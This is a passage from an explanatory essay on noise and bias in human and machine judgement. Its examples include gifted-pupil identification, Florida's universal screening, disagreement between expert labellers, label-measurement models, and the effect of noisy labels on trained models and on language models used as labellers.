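A nomination stage may still be worth having, because testing costs money and lesson time. McBee and colleagues recommend asking teachers to name every above-average child, since teachers asked for gifted children tend to name only the few who seem exceptional. If ratings correlate with the test at 0.7, testing the top-rated half of the school finds 81 percent of the qualified pupils, compared with 43 percent for testing the top-rated tenth. The researchers also suggest giving everyone a cheaper test. A mediocre test with a reliability of 0.70, taken by every pupil,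 finds 60 percent of the true top tenth, more than any of the three strict nomination systems in the table. But 40 percent of the children it admits don't qualify, compared with about 10 percent under nomination. That error rate is tolerable for an after-school club but much less so for skipping a grade.

The model's weak point is that nominations are scored by their correlation with the test, so a teacher who notices something real that the test doesn't cover counts as a poor judge. McBee and colleagues cite evidence that teachers do add information beyond the test when they are asked to nominate broadly, for example the top quarter of the class. That information would be useful in choosing pupils for a young inventors' programme, but the test would be a better guide for accelerated algebra.

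### How much depends on the teacher

A correlation of 0.48 or 0.73 does not show why teachers' ratings and test scores differ. Teachers may share an idea of giftedness that doesn't match what the test measures, or each teacher may have a different idea.

D. Betsy McCoach and colleagues, in *How Much Teacher Is in Teacher Rating Scales?*, estimated that 10 to 25 percent of the variation in ratings came from who did the rating, after allowing for pupils' ability and achievement. The differences between teachers were between a third and a half of a standard deviation.

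That is level noise, and a cut-off magnifies it. Suppose a district nominates every pupil whose rating is in the top tenth. With two equally able classes, a teacher who is lenient by 0.4 standard deviations, a middle value, would nominate about 17 percent of the pupils, and an equally severe teacher about 3 percent. Nominating the same share of every class would remove the difference but be unfair to a strong class.

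McBee and colleagues used a reliability of 0.95 for the checklist, roughly the average in its manual. That figure measures how consistently one teacher answers different items, so it does not detect differences between teachers. For example, a teacher who is generous on every item looks perfectly reliable. Noise between teachers lowers the correlation between the checklist and the test, so their model allows for it, but does not separate it from other causes of mismatch between the two.

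The mismatch is worse when the school is looking for creativity. On another well-researched checklist, teachers' ratings of pupils' creativity correlated at only 0.14 with a standard test of creative thinking. This low correlation is as much reason to doubt the test as the teachers, because nobody has established which is closer to what people mean by creativity.

### All, any or the average

Many districts now combine several measures, usually an ability test, an achievement test and a teacher's rating. They can require a high score on all of them ("and"), any one of them ("or"), or their average. McBee, Peters and Waterman (2014), in *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems*, compared these rules and simulated the complicated combination that the state of Georgia prescribes. According to Long and colleagues, McBee and colleagues found that "or" identifies far more pupils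 than "and", and that those pupils vary more in readiness.

Suppose 1,000 pupils take three tests of the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.8 and independent noise. The school wants to identify the 100 pupils with the highest true ability, so it sets the cut-off on each test to pass the top 100 scorers.

| Rule | Pupils admitted | Qualified pupils admitted | Unqualified pupils admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
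| One test only | 100 | 68 | 32 |
| All three tests | 41 | 39 | 2 |
| Any of the three | 172 | 93 | 79 |
| Top tenth by average | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The noise in every test averages zero, but under the "and" rule it works almost entirely against the pupils, because one bad day out of three is enough to exclude a child. Under "or", one good day is enough to admit one. Only averaging lets good and bad days cancel, as it does with several markers. (A nomination stage followed by a test is an "and" rule too, which is the underlying reason it loses so many pupils.)

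The example assumes that all three tests measure one thing. A district that regards mathematical and verbal talent as separate kinds of giftedness may want the "or" rule, and then many of the 79 "unqualified" pupils are gifted in one of those ways. Choosing a rule is partly choosing a definition of giftedness, but I doubt many districts consider numbers like these when they choose.

### Florida tests everyone

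The errors so far have been noise or differences of definition, but nominations can also be biased. The best evidence comes from a large Florida district, which K-12 Dive reports to be Broward County. Card and Giuliano (2016) describe it in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*.

Florida required an IQ of at least 130 for gifted status, or 116 for pupils who were still learning English or whose families were poor enough to qualify for free or reduced-price school lunches. Even with the lower bar, only 28 percent of the district's gifted third-graders were Black or Hispanic, compared with 60 percent of all its pupils. In spring 2005 the district began giving every second-grader a non-verbal test that took less than an hour. A high score led to a full IQ test with a psychologist. Parents and teachers could still refer children, and the IQ thresholds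 stayed the same.

Card and Giuliano compared third-graders in the two years before the change with those in the two years after. The last column adjusts for trends in the district's population.

| Third-graders | Gifted, 2004–05 | Gifted, 2006–07 | Rise after allowing for trend (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.3% | 5.5% | 1.5 |
| Disadvantaged (lower IQ threshold) | 1.4% | 4.3% | 2.5 |
| Others | 5.1% | 6.6% | 0.6 |
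| White | 5.8% | 7.6% | 0.7 |
| Black | 1.1% | 2.7% | 0.9 |
| Hispanic | 2.1% | 5.7% | 2.7 |

The share of disadvantaged pupils identified as gifted nearly tripled, while the small rises for White and non-disadvantaged pupils could be due to chance. Many of the newly identified children had IQs well above the threshold, so the old system had missed more than borderline cases. The district cut its funding for IQ testing in 2007 and suspended the screening in 2010, and by 2011 the share of gifted third-graders was back to its old level. Some of the gain should have lasted if the programme had worked by teaching teachers whom to look for.

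The Florida results don't show whose bias it was. Teachers may have overlooked poor children, but parents also made referrals, and some paid for private tests to avoid the wait.

### Equal scores, unequal chances

Jason Grissom and Christopher Redding of Vanderbilt University looked at teachers more directly, using a federal study that followed a national sample of children from kindergarten. Black pupils were 66 percent less likely than White pupils to enter a gifted programme, and Hispanic pupils 47 percent less likely, according to the American Educational Research Association's *Does Student Race Affect “Gifted” Assignment?* *Diverse: Issues In Higher Education* reports that differences in test scores accounted for much of the gap for Hispanic pupils but not for Black pupils. Among pupils with identical high scores in mathematics and reading, about 6 percent of White, Hispanic and Asian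 pupils entered a gifted programme, compared with 2.8 percent of Black pupils (Sparks, 2016, in *Assessment Report Roundup*). The gap largely disappeared when Black pupils had a Black teacher.

Noise complicates this comparison because two pupils with the same score can have different expected true scores if their groups have different averages. Each pupil's expected true score regresses towards their own group's average. With a test reliability of 0.9 and group averages 0.7 standard deviations apart, the expected true scores differ by 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.07 standard deviations. That difference might lower a rate of 6 percent to about 5 percent, so it can't explain a rate of 2.8 percent.

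The result for Black teachers is harder to interpret. Black teachers may recognise talent that other teachers overlook, but pupils may also work harder for them, and parents may feel more comfortable asking them for a referral. Only the first explanation involves bias in teachers' judgement.

Formal ratings show a different pattern from referrals. In the seven districts that Long and colleagues studied, teachers rated every child on a scale. The gap between White and Black pupils was smaller in those ratings than in achievement scores in all seven districts, and smaller than in ability scores in six. In one large district the gap was 0.69 standard deviations on the ability test and 0.25 in the teachers' ratings. These smaller gaps do not show that the ratings are fairer, because noise enlarges the spread of ratings, which shrinks any gap measured in standard deviations. Teachers also tend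 to compare children with their classmates, which hides differences between schools in a segregated district.

Long and colleagues applied 64 identification systems to these pupils, varying the measures, the combination rule, the cut-off and whether pupils competed within their school or across the district. The published version, *How You Identify Determines Who You Identify* (2026), covers 40,834 pupils in 519 schools. No system identified pupils of colour or pupils from poor families in proportion to their numbers, though having pupils compete within their school helped where schools differed a lot. This disparity alone does not prove that the measures are biased, since children who have had worse schooling may really be less ready for advanced work. The Florida comparison is stronger evidence of bias because it holds the IQ standard fixed and changes only who takes the test.

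### A noisy gate and a biased gate

Two hypothetical districts each have 100 qualified pupils. In the first, teachers nominate qualified pupils more or less at random, each with a 60 percent chance. In the second, they always nominate the 60 who speak up in class and never the 40 who are quiet or still learning English. Both districts find about 60 pupils in the first year. A mother whose child wasn't nominated can't tell from that case alone which kind of district she lives in.

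The districts differ when you compare groups, but the comparison requires scores for the children whom nobody nominated. A district that tests only nominees has no record of the pupils it missed, so it can't compare the share of qualified quiet children who were identified with the share of qualified talkative ones. Florida could make the comparison only after it had tested everyone. If the losses had been purely random, they would have been roughly in proportion across groups, and universal screening would have raised every group's rate by a similar factor. Instead, after adjusting for trends, the rate rose by about 180 percent for disadvantaged pupils and about 12 percent for the others.

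The two districts also differ over time. If teachers in the noisy district nominate afresh each year, 84 of the 100 pupils will have been nominated at least once after two years and 94 after three. In the biased district the number stays at 60. The improvement in the noisy district depends on errors being independent from year to year, so it is smaller if children keep the same teacher, because that teacher's stable pattern noise would repeat.

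Repeating the *test* is riskier if a single pass is enough, because each extra attempt gives a child who doesn't qualify another chance to pass by luck, as with the trainee observers who could retake the kappa test. Parents who can pay for private testing can also buy more attempts. Averaging the scores removes the advantage of extra attempts, but it doesn't help children with little English if the test puts them at a disadvantage.

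Universal testing removes the noise and bias of nominations, but it leaves any errors in the test and any later stage of selection. In Florida, parents' and teachers' views and a checklist of "gifted indicators" still counted after the IQ test. Among third-graders in 2006–07, 7.7 percent of non-disadvantaged pupils had a qualifying IQ score on record and 6.6 percent had the gifted label, a ratio of 86 percent. Among disadvantaged pupils the figures were 6.4 and 4.3 percent, a ratio of 67 percent. Some of that difference may come from the records, because a few children's status changed between the test and third grade, but the checklist would be the next place to look for bias.

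## When disagreement between experts is not error

Two experts on the same project can disagree without either making a mistake, just as schools can define "gifted" differently. *Modernizing Ground Truth* gives the example of a tutor's hint that one expert labels "effective scaffolding", meaning support that lets a student do something they couldn't yet do alone. Another expert, with an equally respectable view of teaching, labels the same hint "giving away the answer".

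If a project needs one label and either of two experts might have supplied it, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would call the difference between the experts' labels noise. *Modernizing Ground Truth* uses the term *valid pedagogical ambiguity* for cases where people with different views of teaching reach equally defensible interpretations.

### One voice or several readings

Kahneman told Nesterak that he was mainly concerned with organisations that want to judge "with one voice". Suppose a tutoring company pays a bonus to tutors whose hints count as scaffolding. A tutor who misses the bonus only because the second expert reviewed the session has a fair complaint, even though both experts had good reasons. As with prison sentences, this is true even if nobody knows the right answer. The company can adopt either reading, but it has to apply the same one to every tutor.

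The word "defensible" also calls for caution, because professionals can nearly always defend their verdicts. Kahneman said that judges see their own sense of justice as the proper measuring instrument and resist attempts to make them more uniform. If a good argument were enough to make noise count as legitimate difference, auditors would find hardly any noise among judges, even though offenders would still serve very different sentences for the same crime.

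As with film reviewers, Kahneman does not treat disagreement as error in creative work, or in teams whose members have different expertise and each judge part of a problem. A psychologist and a mathematics teacher who assess the same child for a gifted programme should notice different things. But two experts who label the same hint from the same list of codes are doing the same job, so this exception doesn't cover them.

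The argument that disagreement need not be error comes partly from researchers who train computer programs on labelled text. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts that a majority vote makes sense for a question like "Does this image contain a bird?" It makes much less sense for "Is this comment toxic?", or for deciding whether someone who answers "Everything ok?" with "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no. Plank defines *human label variation* as plausible variation in labels, which can arise because the item is ambiguous, the labeller is unsure, people really disagree, or several answers are correct. It doesn't include errors, such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all be right. One study that Plank cites found plausible variation in at least 20 percent of its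 data.

If some variation is legitimate, forcing labellers to agree destroys information. *Modernizing Ground Truth* criticises studies whose only account of their method is that the labellers discussed disagreements until kappa reached 0.80. Readers of such a study can't tell whether the discussions corrected slips or removed a reasonable second reading. The paper recommends letting labellers give an item several labels and record how confident they are.

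Experts can also disagree because researchers have defined the construct badly. "Scaffolding" might describe what the tutor said or what the student then managed to do. Two experts may agree that the tutor's hint named the next step and that the student did the rest alone, but disagree about which of these facts the label should record. Separate labels would remove that kind of disagreement. Thomas and colleagues describe a project that tried this with offensive messages. Its labellers recorded separately whether a message contained offensive words, whether it was offensive on a more lenient reading, and how it would sound coming from a member of the group it mentioned. This didn't always improve agreement, so not all disagreement comes from combining several questions in one label.

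The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because noise is only *unwanted* variability, and whether variability is unwanted depends on what the labels are for. A researcher who studies how tutors give hints has good reason to keep both readings, while the company that pays the bonus needs only one. There is still a dispute over how much of the disagreement in a given set of labels comes from considered readings rather than slips, which is partly an empirical question.

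### Labels as measurements

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement, like a reading from an instrument. Suppose labeller $i$ labels item $j$ on occasion $t$. The simplest version of their model assumes one true answer per item:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the truth about the item, $\beta_j$ is its difficulty, $\rho_i$ is the labeller's steady tendencies, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is the effect of momentary circumstances, such as tiredness. When the labels are categories, the sum is a hidden score that determines the probability of a correct label.

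Chew and colleagues illustrate the error terms with examples from fact-checking. Two labellers might both call a false claim about coffee and depression "unverifiable" because it is hard to judge. One labeller might get a claim about vitamin D wrong every time for lack of medical knowledge. Another might know that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but still mark that claim "false" once through inattention.

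For some tasks, Chew and colleagues replace the single truth $\mu_j$ with a truth for each labeller:

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

The new term, $\delta_{ij}$, is the labeller's own lasting interpretation of that item. One person might always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another never does, and each would still agree with their own label later.

Each term has a near equivalent in the vocabulary of *Noise*:

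| Term | What it covers | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_j$ | The item is hard for everyone | Bias on that item, if it pushes everyone the same way |
| $\rho_i$ | A labeller's tendency across all items | Level noise |
| $\delta_{ij}$ | A labeller's lasting reading of one item | Stable pattern noise |
| $\sigma_{ijt}$ | Tiredness, distraction and other passing influences | Occasion noise |

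Kahneman and his co-authors count $\delta_{ij}$ as error, while Chew and colleagues count it as part of the truth. Its size is the same either way, so no calculation can settle which is right. Labels alone also can't separate $\mu_j$ from $\beta_j$. Both depend only on the item, so we can estimate only their sum from the labels.

A calculation can show whether a model with a single truth or one with a truth for each labeller fits a task better. Chew and colleagues propose that labellers judge whether one another's labels make sense. If people disagree mainly because some items are hard for everybody, the differences between items should be much larger than the differences between people, which supports a single truth. If they disagree mainly because particular people see things differently, the differences between labellers, and between pairs of people, should be much larger than the differences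 between items, which supports a truth for each labeller.

### Labellers who judged their own labels

Chew and colleagues tested the model on *VariErr NLI*, a dataset that Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built to separate error from legitimate variation. Four labellers read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and explained each choice in a sentence. At least a month later, they read all 1,933 labels and explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

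In one pair of sentences, the first was that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints, and the second was that they can cost as much as $5. Two of the four labellers chose "neither" because the text gives no upper limit, and all four later accepted that reasoning. Another labeller judged that the second sentence followed from the first, but everyone later rejected this, including the labeller who had chosen it. The fourth chose "contradiction" because the price in the text is in cents, not dollars. That labeller later rejected the label, but two of the other three accepted it.

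Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it stands by their explanation, so "contradiction" is an error here even though two people chose it. The table shows how the labels changed when the team kept only those that passed a check.

| Labels kept | Number | Different labels per item | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
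| Those whose authors stood by them | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those that at least two of the other three accepted | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Labellers stood by 89 percent of their own labels, so most of the disagreement did not come from slips they would later take back. Some of it did, because agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the labels they no longer stood by were removed. The further rise to 0.69 is less informative, because removing labels that colleagues don't accept is almost bound to leave labels on which colleagues agree.

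The 89 percent may overstate how steady the labellers were. They judged whether an explanation made sense, and a person can accept an explanation without being willing to give the same label again. They also saw the other labellers' explanations in the second round, so some may have changed their minds because of a better argument rather than to correct a slip. The sentence pairs came from items on which earlier labellers had disagreed, so the results don't show how common legitimate variation is in ordinary text.

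Chew and colleagues used these second-round judgements to test which version of their model fits. They estimated how much each source contributed to whether a judge accepted a label:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| How readily the judge accepts labels in general | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The particular pairing of labeller and judge | 0.23 |
| How acceptable the labeller's work is in general | 0.02 |

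They conclude that the task fits a separate truth for each labeller better than a single truth, but by their own criterion the result is mixed. A truth for each labeller requires the labeller and pair variances to be much larger than the item variance, and together they are about a quarter of it. A single truth requires the item variance to be much larger than all the others, but it is smaller than the variance between judges. The variance between judges is the largest component and comes mainly from differences in strictness, which are level noise and don't show that people read the sentences differently.

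The variance for pairs is the best evidence of lasting differences in interpretation, but it has other possible explanations. The sixteen pairings include each person judging their own labels, so some of the variance may come from people favouring their own reasoning. Chew and colleagues add that two people may accept each other's labels because they share a shortcut, such as relying on words that appear in both sentences, or because they learned from the same examples. All the estimates of differences between people are also very uncertain because they are based on only four people.

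In a separate analysis, Chew and colleagues treated the most widely accepted label as correct, and classed an item as ambiguous if people had accepted more than one label for it. The odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. This difference mostly reflects the decision to allow only one correct answer, since anyone who chose another acceptable label was automatically counted as wrong.

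Chew and colleagues' study has no good measure of occasion noise, because nobody labelled the same sentence twice. Its two "trials" are two ways of scoring the same label as right or wrong.

### When noise turns into bias

One person's consistent leaning is noise in a team only while colleagues lean in other ways, so recruitment can turn noise into bias. Suppose half a team took a course which taught that any hint naming the next step gives away the answer. The team disagrees about many hints, so its kappa is low. If the project later hires only people from that course, its kappa will rise. If the course is wrong about hints, the labels will be biased. If both views are defensible, the labels will no longer show the second one.

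Hilbert (2012), in *Toward a Synthesis of Cognitive Biases*, claims that random error inside one person's mind can produce errors that all go in the same direction. Suppose a teacher observes a pupil at 100 moments, and the pupil is engaged at 90 of them. The teacher then misremembers one moment in ten, at random. About 9 of the 90 engaged moments are remembered as disengaged, but only 1 of the 10 disengaged moments is remembered as engaged, so the teacher remembers about 82 engaged moments. If the pupil was engaged at only 10 of the 100 moments, the teacher remembers about 18. Although the slips are random, any teacher with this kind of memory will tend to underrate the most engaged pupils and overrate the least engaged.

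Psychologists call this pattern *conservatism*. In a 1949 experiment, people who briefly saw dots on a screen overestimated small numbers of dots and underestimated large ones. Hilbert shows mathematically that random mixing of this kind can produce eight known biases, including overconfidence and the tendency to see links between unrelated things.

Mixing up memories could create a false link. Suppose a teacher sees 80 incidents involving majority pupils and 20 involving minority pupils, and 10 percent of the incidents in each group are disruptive. The teacher then assigns one memory in ten at random to one of the four combinations of group and behaviour.

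| Group | Incidents seen | Disruptive | Incidents remembered | Disruptive, as remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80 | 8 (10%) | 77 | 9.7 (13%) |
| Minority | 20 | 2 (10%) | 23 | 4.3 (19%) |

The teacher now remembers minority pupils as more disruptive, although the two groups behaved equally well. This happens because stray memories inflate small categories most, and disruptive incidents involving minority pupils are the smallest category. Notes made at the time would help, but averaging many teachers' recollections would not, because they would all tend to err in this direction. The blog post *a paper on bias* (2015) describes experiments in which people formed a stereotype of a minority from invented data that contained no link between group and trait, whether the rare trait was good or bad.

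Hilbert claims only that noise is sufficient to produce these biases. Mental shortcuts, emotions and social pressure could produce them too. Hilbert prefers noise because it is the simplest explanation, but simplicity is weak evidence about what causes a particular teacher's bias. These eight biases are also a small share of the more than fifty that one textbook lists, and Hilbert expects that some of the others, such as anchoring on an initial number, would need a more elaborate model.

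The explanation also works less well when categories differ greatly in size. When people estimate how often each letter appears in English text, they overestimate rare letters and underestimate common ones. The change from over- to underestimation comes at a frequency of about 3.85 percent, the average for 26 letters. Symmetrical noise would put that point at 6.15 percent, halfway between the frequencies of the rarest and most common letters. Hilbert can repair the model by assuming that errors spread evenly over the categories, as in the classroom example, but knows of no plausible psychological reason why memory would work that way.

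The blog post objects that Hilbert doesn't separate faulty processing from sensible caution. Someone who only glimpses a crowd of dots *should* move their estimate towards the average. Suppose pupils' true engagement varies around an average with a variance of 1, and a quick glance adds noise with a variance of 1. A teacher who reports what the glance suggested has a mean squared error of 1. If the teacher moves every estimate halfway to the average, the error falls to 0.5, although the most engaged pupils now get ratings that are too low. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) defends the broader idea that a biased mind can handle uncertainty more efficiently and robustly than an unbiased one.

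Some apparent biases may also depend on how researchers sort their data. The blog post explains a 1994 analysis by Erev, Wallsten and Budescu. For events with a true probability of 90 percent, people's average forecast might be 80 percent, which looks too timid. But when people forecast 90 percent, the events might happen 80 percent of the time, which looks too bold. The same forecasts can produce both results, because noise makes either quantity regress towards the average when researchers group the data by the other.

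Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, raises a related problem for another of Hilbert's eight biases, the tendency to be more overconfident on harder questions. Merkle derived the conditions under which this happens and found that all types of judges show the effect in almost all realistic situations. If nearly any judge would show it, finding it is not evidence that a judge's mind is noisy.

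*Noise and Bias*, a 2026 seminar abstract from LISER, a research institute in Luxembourg, describes a model in which people sometimes weigh up values imprecisely and sometimes use a simpler shortcut, so that both noise and genuine bias affect their judgements. That seems more likely than noise or bias alone. Labellers can therefore share an error without sharing a belief, so retraining their beliefs may not remove it.

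### How to tell error from legitimate difference

Asking both experts to label the same hints again helps here, as it does in a noise audit. If the expert who said "scaffolding" says "giving away the answer" a few weeks later, the original disagreement may have been occasion noise. If both experts repeat their labels on most hints, their views are stable, but they can still be wrong, because someone who has misunderstood the instructions will misunderstand them again. The fingerprint examiners also repeated some of their errors.

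When experts disagree, comparing their reasons can help explain why. If one expert's explanation depends on a mistake, such as overlooking that the student had already written the answer down, the label is an error. If both have the facts right but one writes about the tutor's words and the other about the student's progress, the label's definition needs work. Explanations are most useful when labellers write them while labelling, as they did for VariErr, because explanations written later may not give the real reason. But a convincing explanation doesn't show that a reading is correct, and colleagues may accept it because they share the same blind spot.

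Checking whether experts' training or background predicts their labels can show whether their disagreement is systematic. Suppose four experts label 200 hints, and two of them trained on one course and two on another. Experts from the same course agree on 90 percent of the hints, and experts from different courses on 65 percent. The average over all six pairs is 73 percent, the same as if every pair agreed on 73 percent, so only the breakdown by training shows that the disagreement is systematic. The breakdown does not show that both groups are right. One group may know less, as when specialists and novices label the same medical images.

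Thomas and colleagues describe a study that used labellers' education, subject knowledge and response times to predict who would match experts' labels. This helps to find reliable labellers if the experts are right, but it would count people with a well-founded minority view as unreliable. Such a test also requires researchers to record who gave each label, which is why Plank urges them to publish individual labels and, where responsible, information about the labellers. If all the labellers have the same background, the test cannot show whether background affects their labels.

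Researchers can check labels against an outcome. Thomas and colleagues describe a study in which trainee tutors wrote what they would say to a student who had made a mistake, and also answered a multiple-choice question on the same skill. Human graders' scores for the written answers correlated at 0.42 with the multiple-choice scores. This is some evidence, independent of agreement between graders, that the scores measured the skill. The correlation is modest, partly because the test had few questions.

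Researchers can also test a whole labelling scheme by using it. Tutor CoPilot is an AI system that suggests teaching strategies to tutors during a session. Tutors with access to it used more of the strategies that experts recommend, and their students mastered more than a comparison group did. Students of lower-rated tutors gained the most. Thomas and colleagues note that the study didn't relate the use of each strategy to students' gains. The results therefore support the scheme as a whole but can't show whether a particular hint deserved its label.

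Researchers could check whether students who received the disputed hints solved the next problem unaided. If they usually did, that would favour the expert who said "scaffolding". But tutors probably give fuller hints to students who are struggling, so poor results afterwards might reflect the students rather than the hints. The choice of outcome also favours one side, because the expert who said "giving away the answer" may accept that such hints help with the next problem and still believe that, over a year, they teach students to wait for help.

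## What noisy and biased labels do to trained models, and how language models label

A company that makes classroom software might pay people to label 10,000 video clips "engaged" or "disengaged", train a model on those labels, and run it on millions of new clips. Some of the labels will be wrong. How much harm these errors do, in both training and testing, depends on whether they are noise or bias.

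### Why random errors partly cancel in training

Training adjusts a model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. When the model can't distinguish many of the clips, it can't fit each label separately, so it learns what share of the group has each label. Suppose 1,000 clips show pupils typing steadily, all of them engaged, and the labellers get a random 10 percent wrong. The model learns that such clips have a 90 percent chance of showing an engaged pupil. If it outputs the more likely label, it in effect takes a majority vote across the clips and correctly labels them all as engaged, even though a tenth of the labels it learned from were wrong.

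Another 1,000 clips show pupils absorbed in a problem without moving, and every labeller mistakes their stillness for boredom. The model learns to classify such pupils as disengaged. More clips of the same kind make it more confident, because their labels all contain the same mistake.

Some algebra shows how much random error training can absorb. Let $p$ be the true chance that a clip of some kind shows an engaged pupil, and suppose labellers flip a share $e$ of all labels at random. The chance that such a clip has the label "engaged" is

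$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e,$$

which rearranges to

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If $e$ is below one half, $p'$ is on the same side of one half as $p$, so the more likely label stays the same.

### When the cancelling fails

Random labelling errors cancel out only over many similar examples. If only three clips show a pupil using sign language to discuss a problem, there is about a 3 percent chance that most of them have the wrong label. With 1,000 such clips, the chance is practically zero. A large model can also memorise individual clips with their wrong labels and repeat the errors on similar clips.

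The algebra also assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. Suppose labellers mark 40 percent of engaged pupils as disengaged and never make the opposite mistake. Among clips with a 70 percent chance of showing an engaged pupil, only 42 percent will be labelled "engaged", so the model will classify all of them as disengaged.

Errors must also be unrelated to anything the model can detect. A strict labeller and a lenient one produce level noise if they divide the clips between them at random. But if the strict labeller labels every clip from one school, the model can learn to label pupils in that school's uniform as disengaged.

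Random labelling errors change the probability of each label even when the most likely label stays the same. If 5 percent of clips show a disengaged pupil and labellers flip a random 10 percent of labels, 14 percent of the clips will be labelled "disengaged". A model that reproduces these labels will therefore predict almost three times the true rate of disengagement. Chew and colleagues cite research by Gruber and others which found that errors with no pattern at the level of individual labels can still give a trained model a systematic bias.

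*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) traces a shared error from human labellers to a model trained on their labels. The labellers decided whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, which are cancerous cells. People who rarely see blasts become less willing to label a cell as one. In a laboratory experiment where only 10 percent of the images were blasts, students missed 51 percent of them on average, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more.

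In a field experiment on a commercial labelling platform, 20 percent of the images showed blasts. When blasts were equally rare in the images used to give labellers feedback, individuals answering yes or no missed 35 to 40 percent of the blasts. Combining nine labels for each image reduced the misses to 28 percent, and image-recognition networks trained on the combined labels missed 24 percent of the blasts in new images. Combining labels and training each removed some of the error, but the model still reproduced most of the error that labellers shared. Engagement datasets may have the same problem because they contain so few disengaged pupils.

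### Testing on wrong labels

Developers hold back some labelled cases, the *test set*, to measure how good a model is. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of labels that the model matches.

Suppose a test set has 100 pupils and a random 10 of the labels are wrong. A perfect model matches the 90 correct labels and none of the others, so it scores about 90 percent. An imperfect model also gets credit whenever its error coincides with a labeller's. If it is right about a share $a$ of the pupils, its expected score is

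$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

A model that classifies 80 percent of pupils correctly therefore scores 74 percent. Random errors pull all scores towards 50 percent, but the better model still scores higher on a large test set, and anyone who knows $e$ can calculate the true accuracy from the score.

Suppose instead that 30 of the 100 pupils are quietly engaged and the labellers mark all 30 as disengaged. Measured against these labels, a perfect model scores 70 percent, while one that makes the same mistake as the labellers scores 100 percent.

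| Model | Right about the pupils | Score with 10 random errors | Score with 30 quiet pupils mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| Calls quiet pupils disengaged | 70% | 66% | 100% |

A developer who relied on the last column would choose the worse model and could then sell it as 100 percent accurate, although it is wrong about every quietly engaged pupil.

If labellers disagree so often that about 10 percent of the labels must be wrong, a model that scores well above 90 percent on a large test set has probably learned to predict the labellers' mistakes. Hardy's lesson-rating models gave reason for the same suspicion, because they matched human raters better than the raters matched one another. Hardy checked them by comparing people's ratings of one lesson with a model's ratings of a different lesson by the same teacher, so that the quirks of a single transcript couldn't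 produce the agreement.

### Language models as labellers

Instead of training their own model, many projects now give a general-purpose language model the label definitions and ask it to label the data. Its errors can also be described as noise and bias, but this is more complicated because a school system with many teachers may use a single model with a single prompt (the written instructions) for every pupil.

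| Variation | What it resembles | When it acts as bias |
|---|---|---|
| The same model and prompt give different answers in different runs | Occasion noise | Rarely |
| A trivial change to the prompt or the text changes the answer | Occasion noise | When one prompt labels the whole dataset |
| One model is stricter than another | Level noise | When everyone uses the same model |
| Models differ on particular cases | Pattern noise | When everyone uses the same model |
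| All models make the same error | Bias | Always |

Run-to-run variation is easier to measure than a teacher's occasion noise, because a model that starts afresh each time has no memory of its earlier judgement. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) had two models score the same 89 passages of text five times each. Claude Opus 5's five scores for a typical passage had a spread of 0.71 points. Claude Sonnet 5's scores often had no spread, but only because it gave the passage zero every time, so its consistency doesn't show that its scores were useful.

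*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested whether superficial edits to a text, such as adding slang or filler words, altered a model's verdict. With one kind of edit at a time, a GPT model changed about 2 percent of its verdicts. A Llama model changed about 12 percent when the text was made informal. These figures measure how often verdicts changed but not in which direction. If the changes usually went against pupils who write informally, they would be a bias, and shuffling or repeating the runs wouldn't remove it.

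Language models can differ widely in how they label the same material. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 whether each of several hundred rules could be settled by a fixed check or needed judgement. On clear cases, kappa between models was 0.92 to 0.99. On passages from financial and AI regulation it was 0.20 to 0.50, and two models leaned one way and two the other. On the rules for a working AI agent, all four leaned the same way. When all four agreed that a fixed check would do, they were right on 97 percent of the regulations but only 83 percent of the agent's rules.

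Some errors seem common to many models. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) reports that models tend to favour whichever option comes first and to favour longer answers, the latter probably because people who rated answers during training tended to reward length. *Modernizing Ground Truth* reports a preference for citations and technical formatting. Putting the options in random order turns the bias towards the first option into noise. Length bias has no equally simple fix, so a model that marked essays with this bias would reward padding in every school that used it.

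A model's decisions can also reflect the views of one profession more than another. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), experts and models assessed people with neurodevelopmental disorders. The models' decisions resembled those of physicians, while psychologists were more likely to judge that a person needed support. If an agency replaced a staff of physicians and psychologists with one of these models, its decisions would become more uniform, and fewer people would probably get help.

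Averaging several models reduces errors they don't share. *Decision System Engineering* gives the example of a model that favours answers written by its own family of models. If only one judge in a panel of four has this preference, averaging their scores reduces its effect to a quarter.

### How closely models match teachers and other experts

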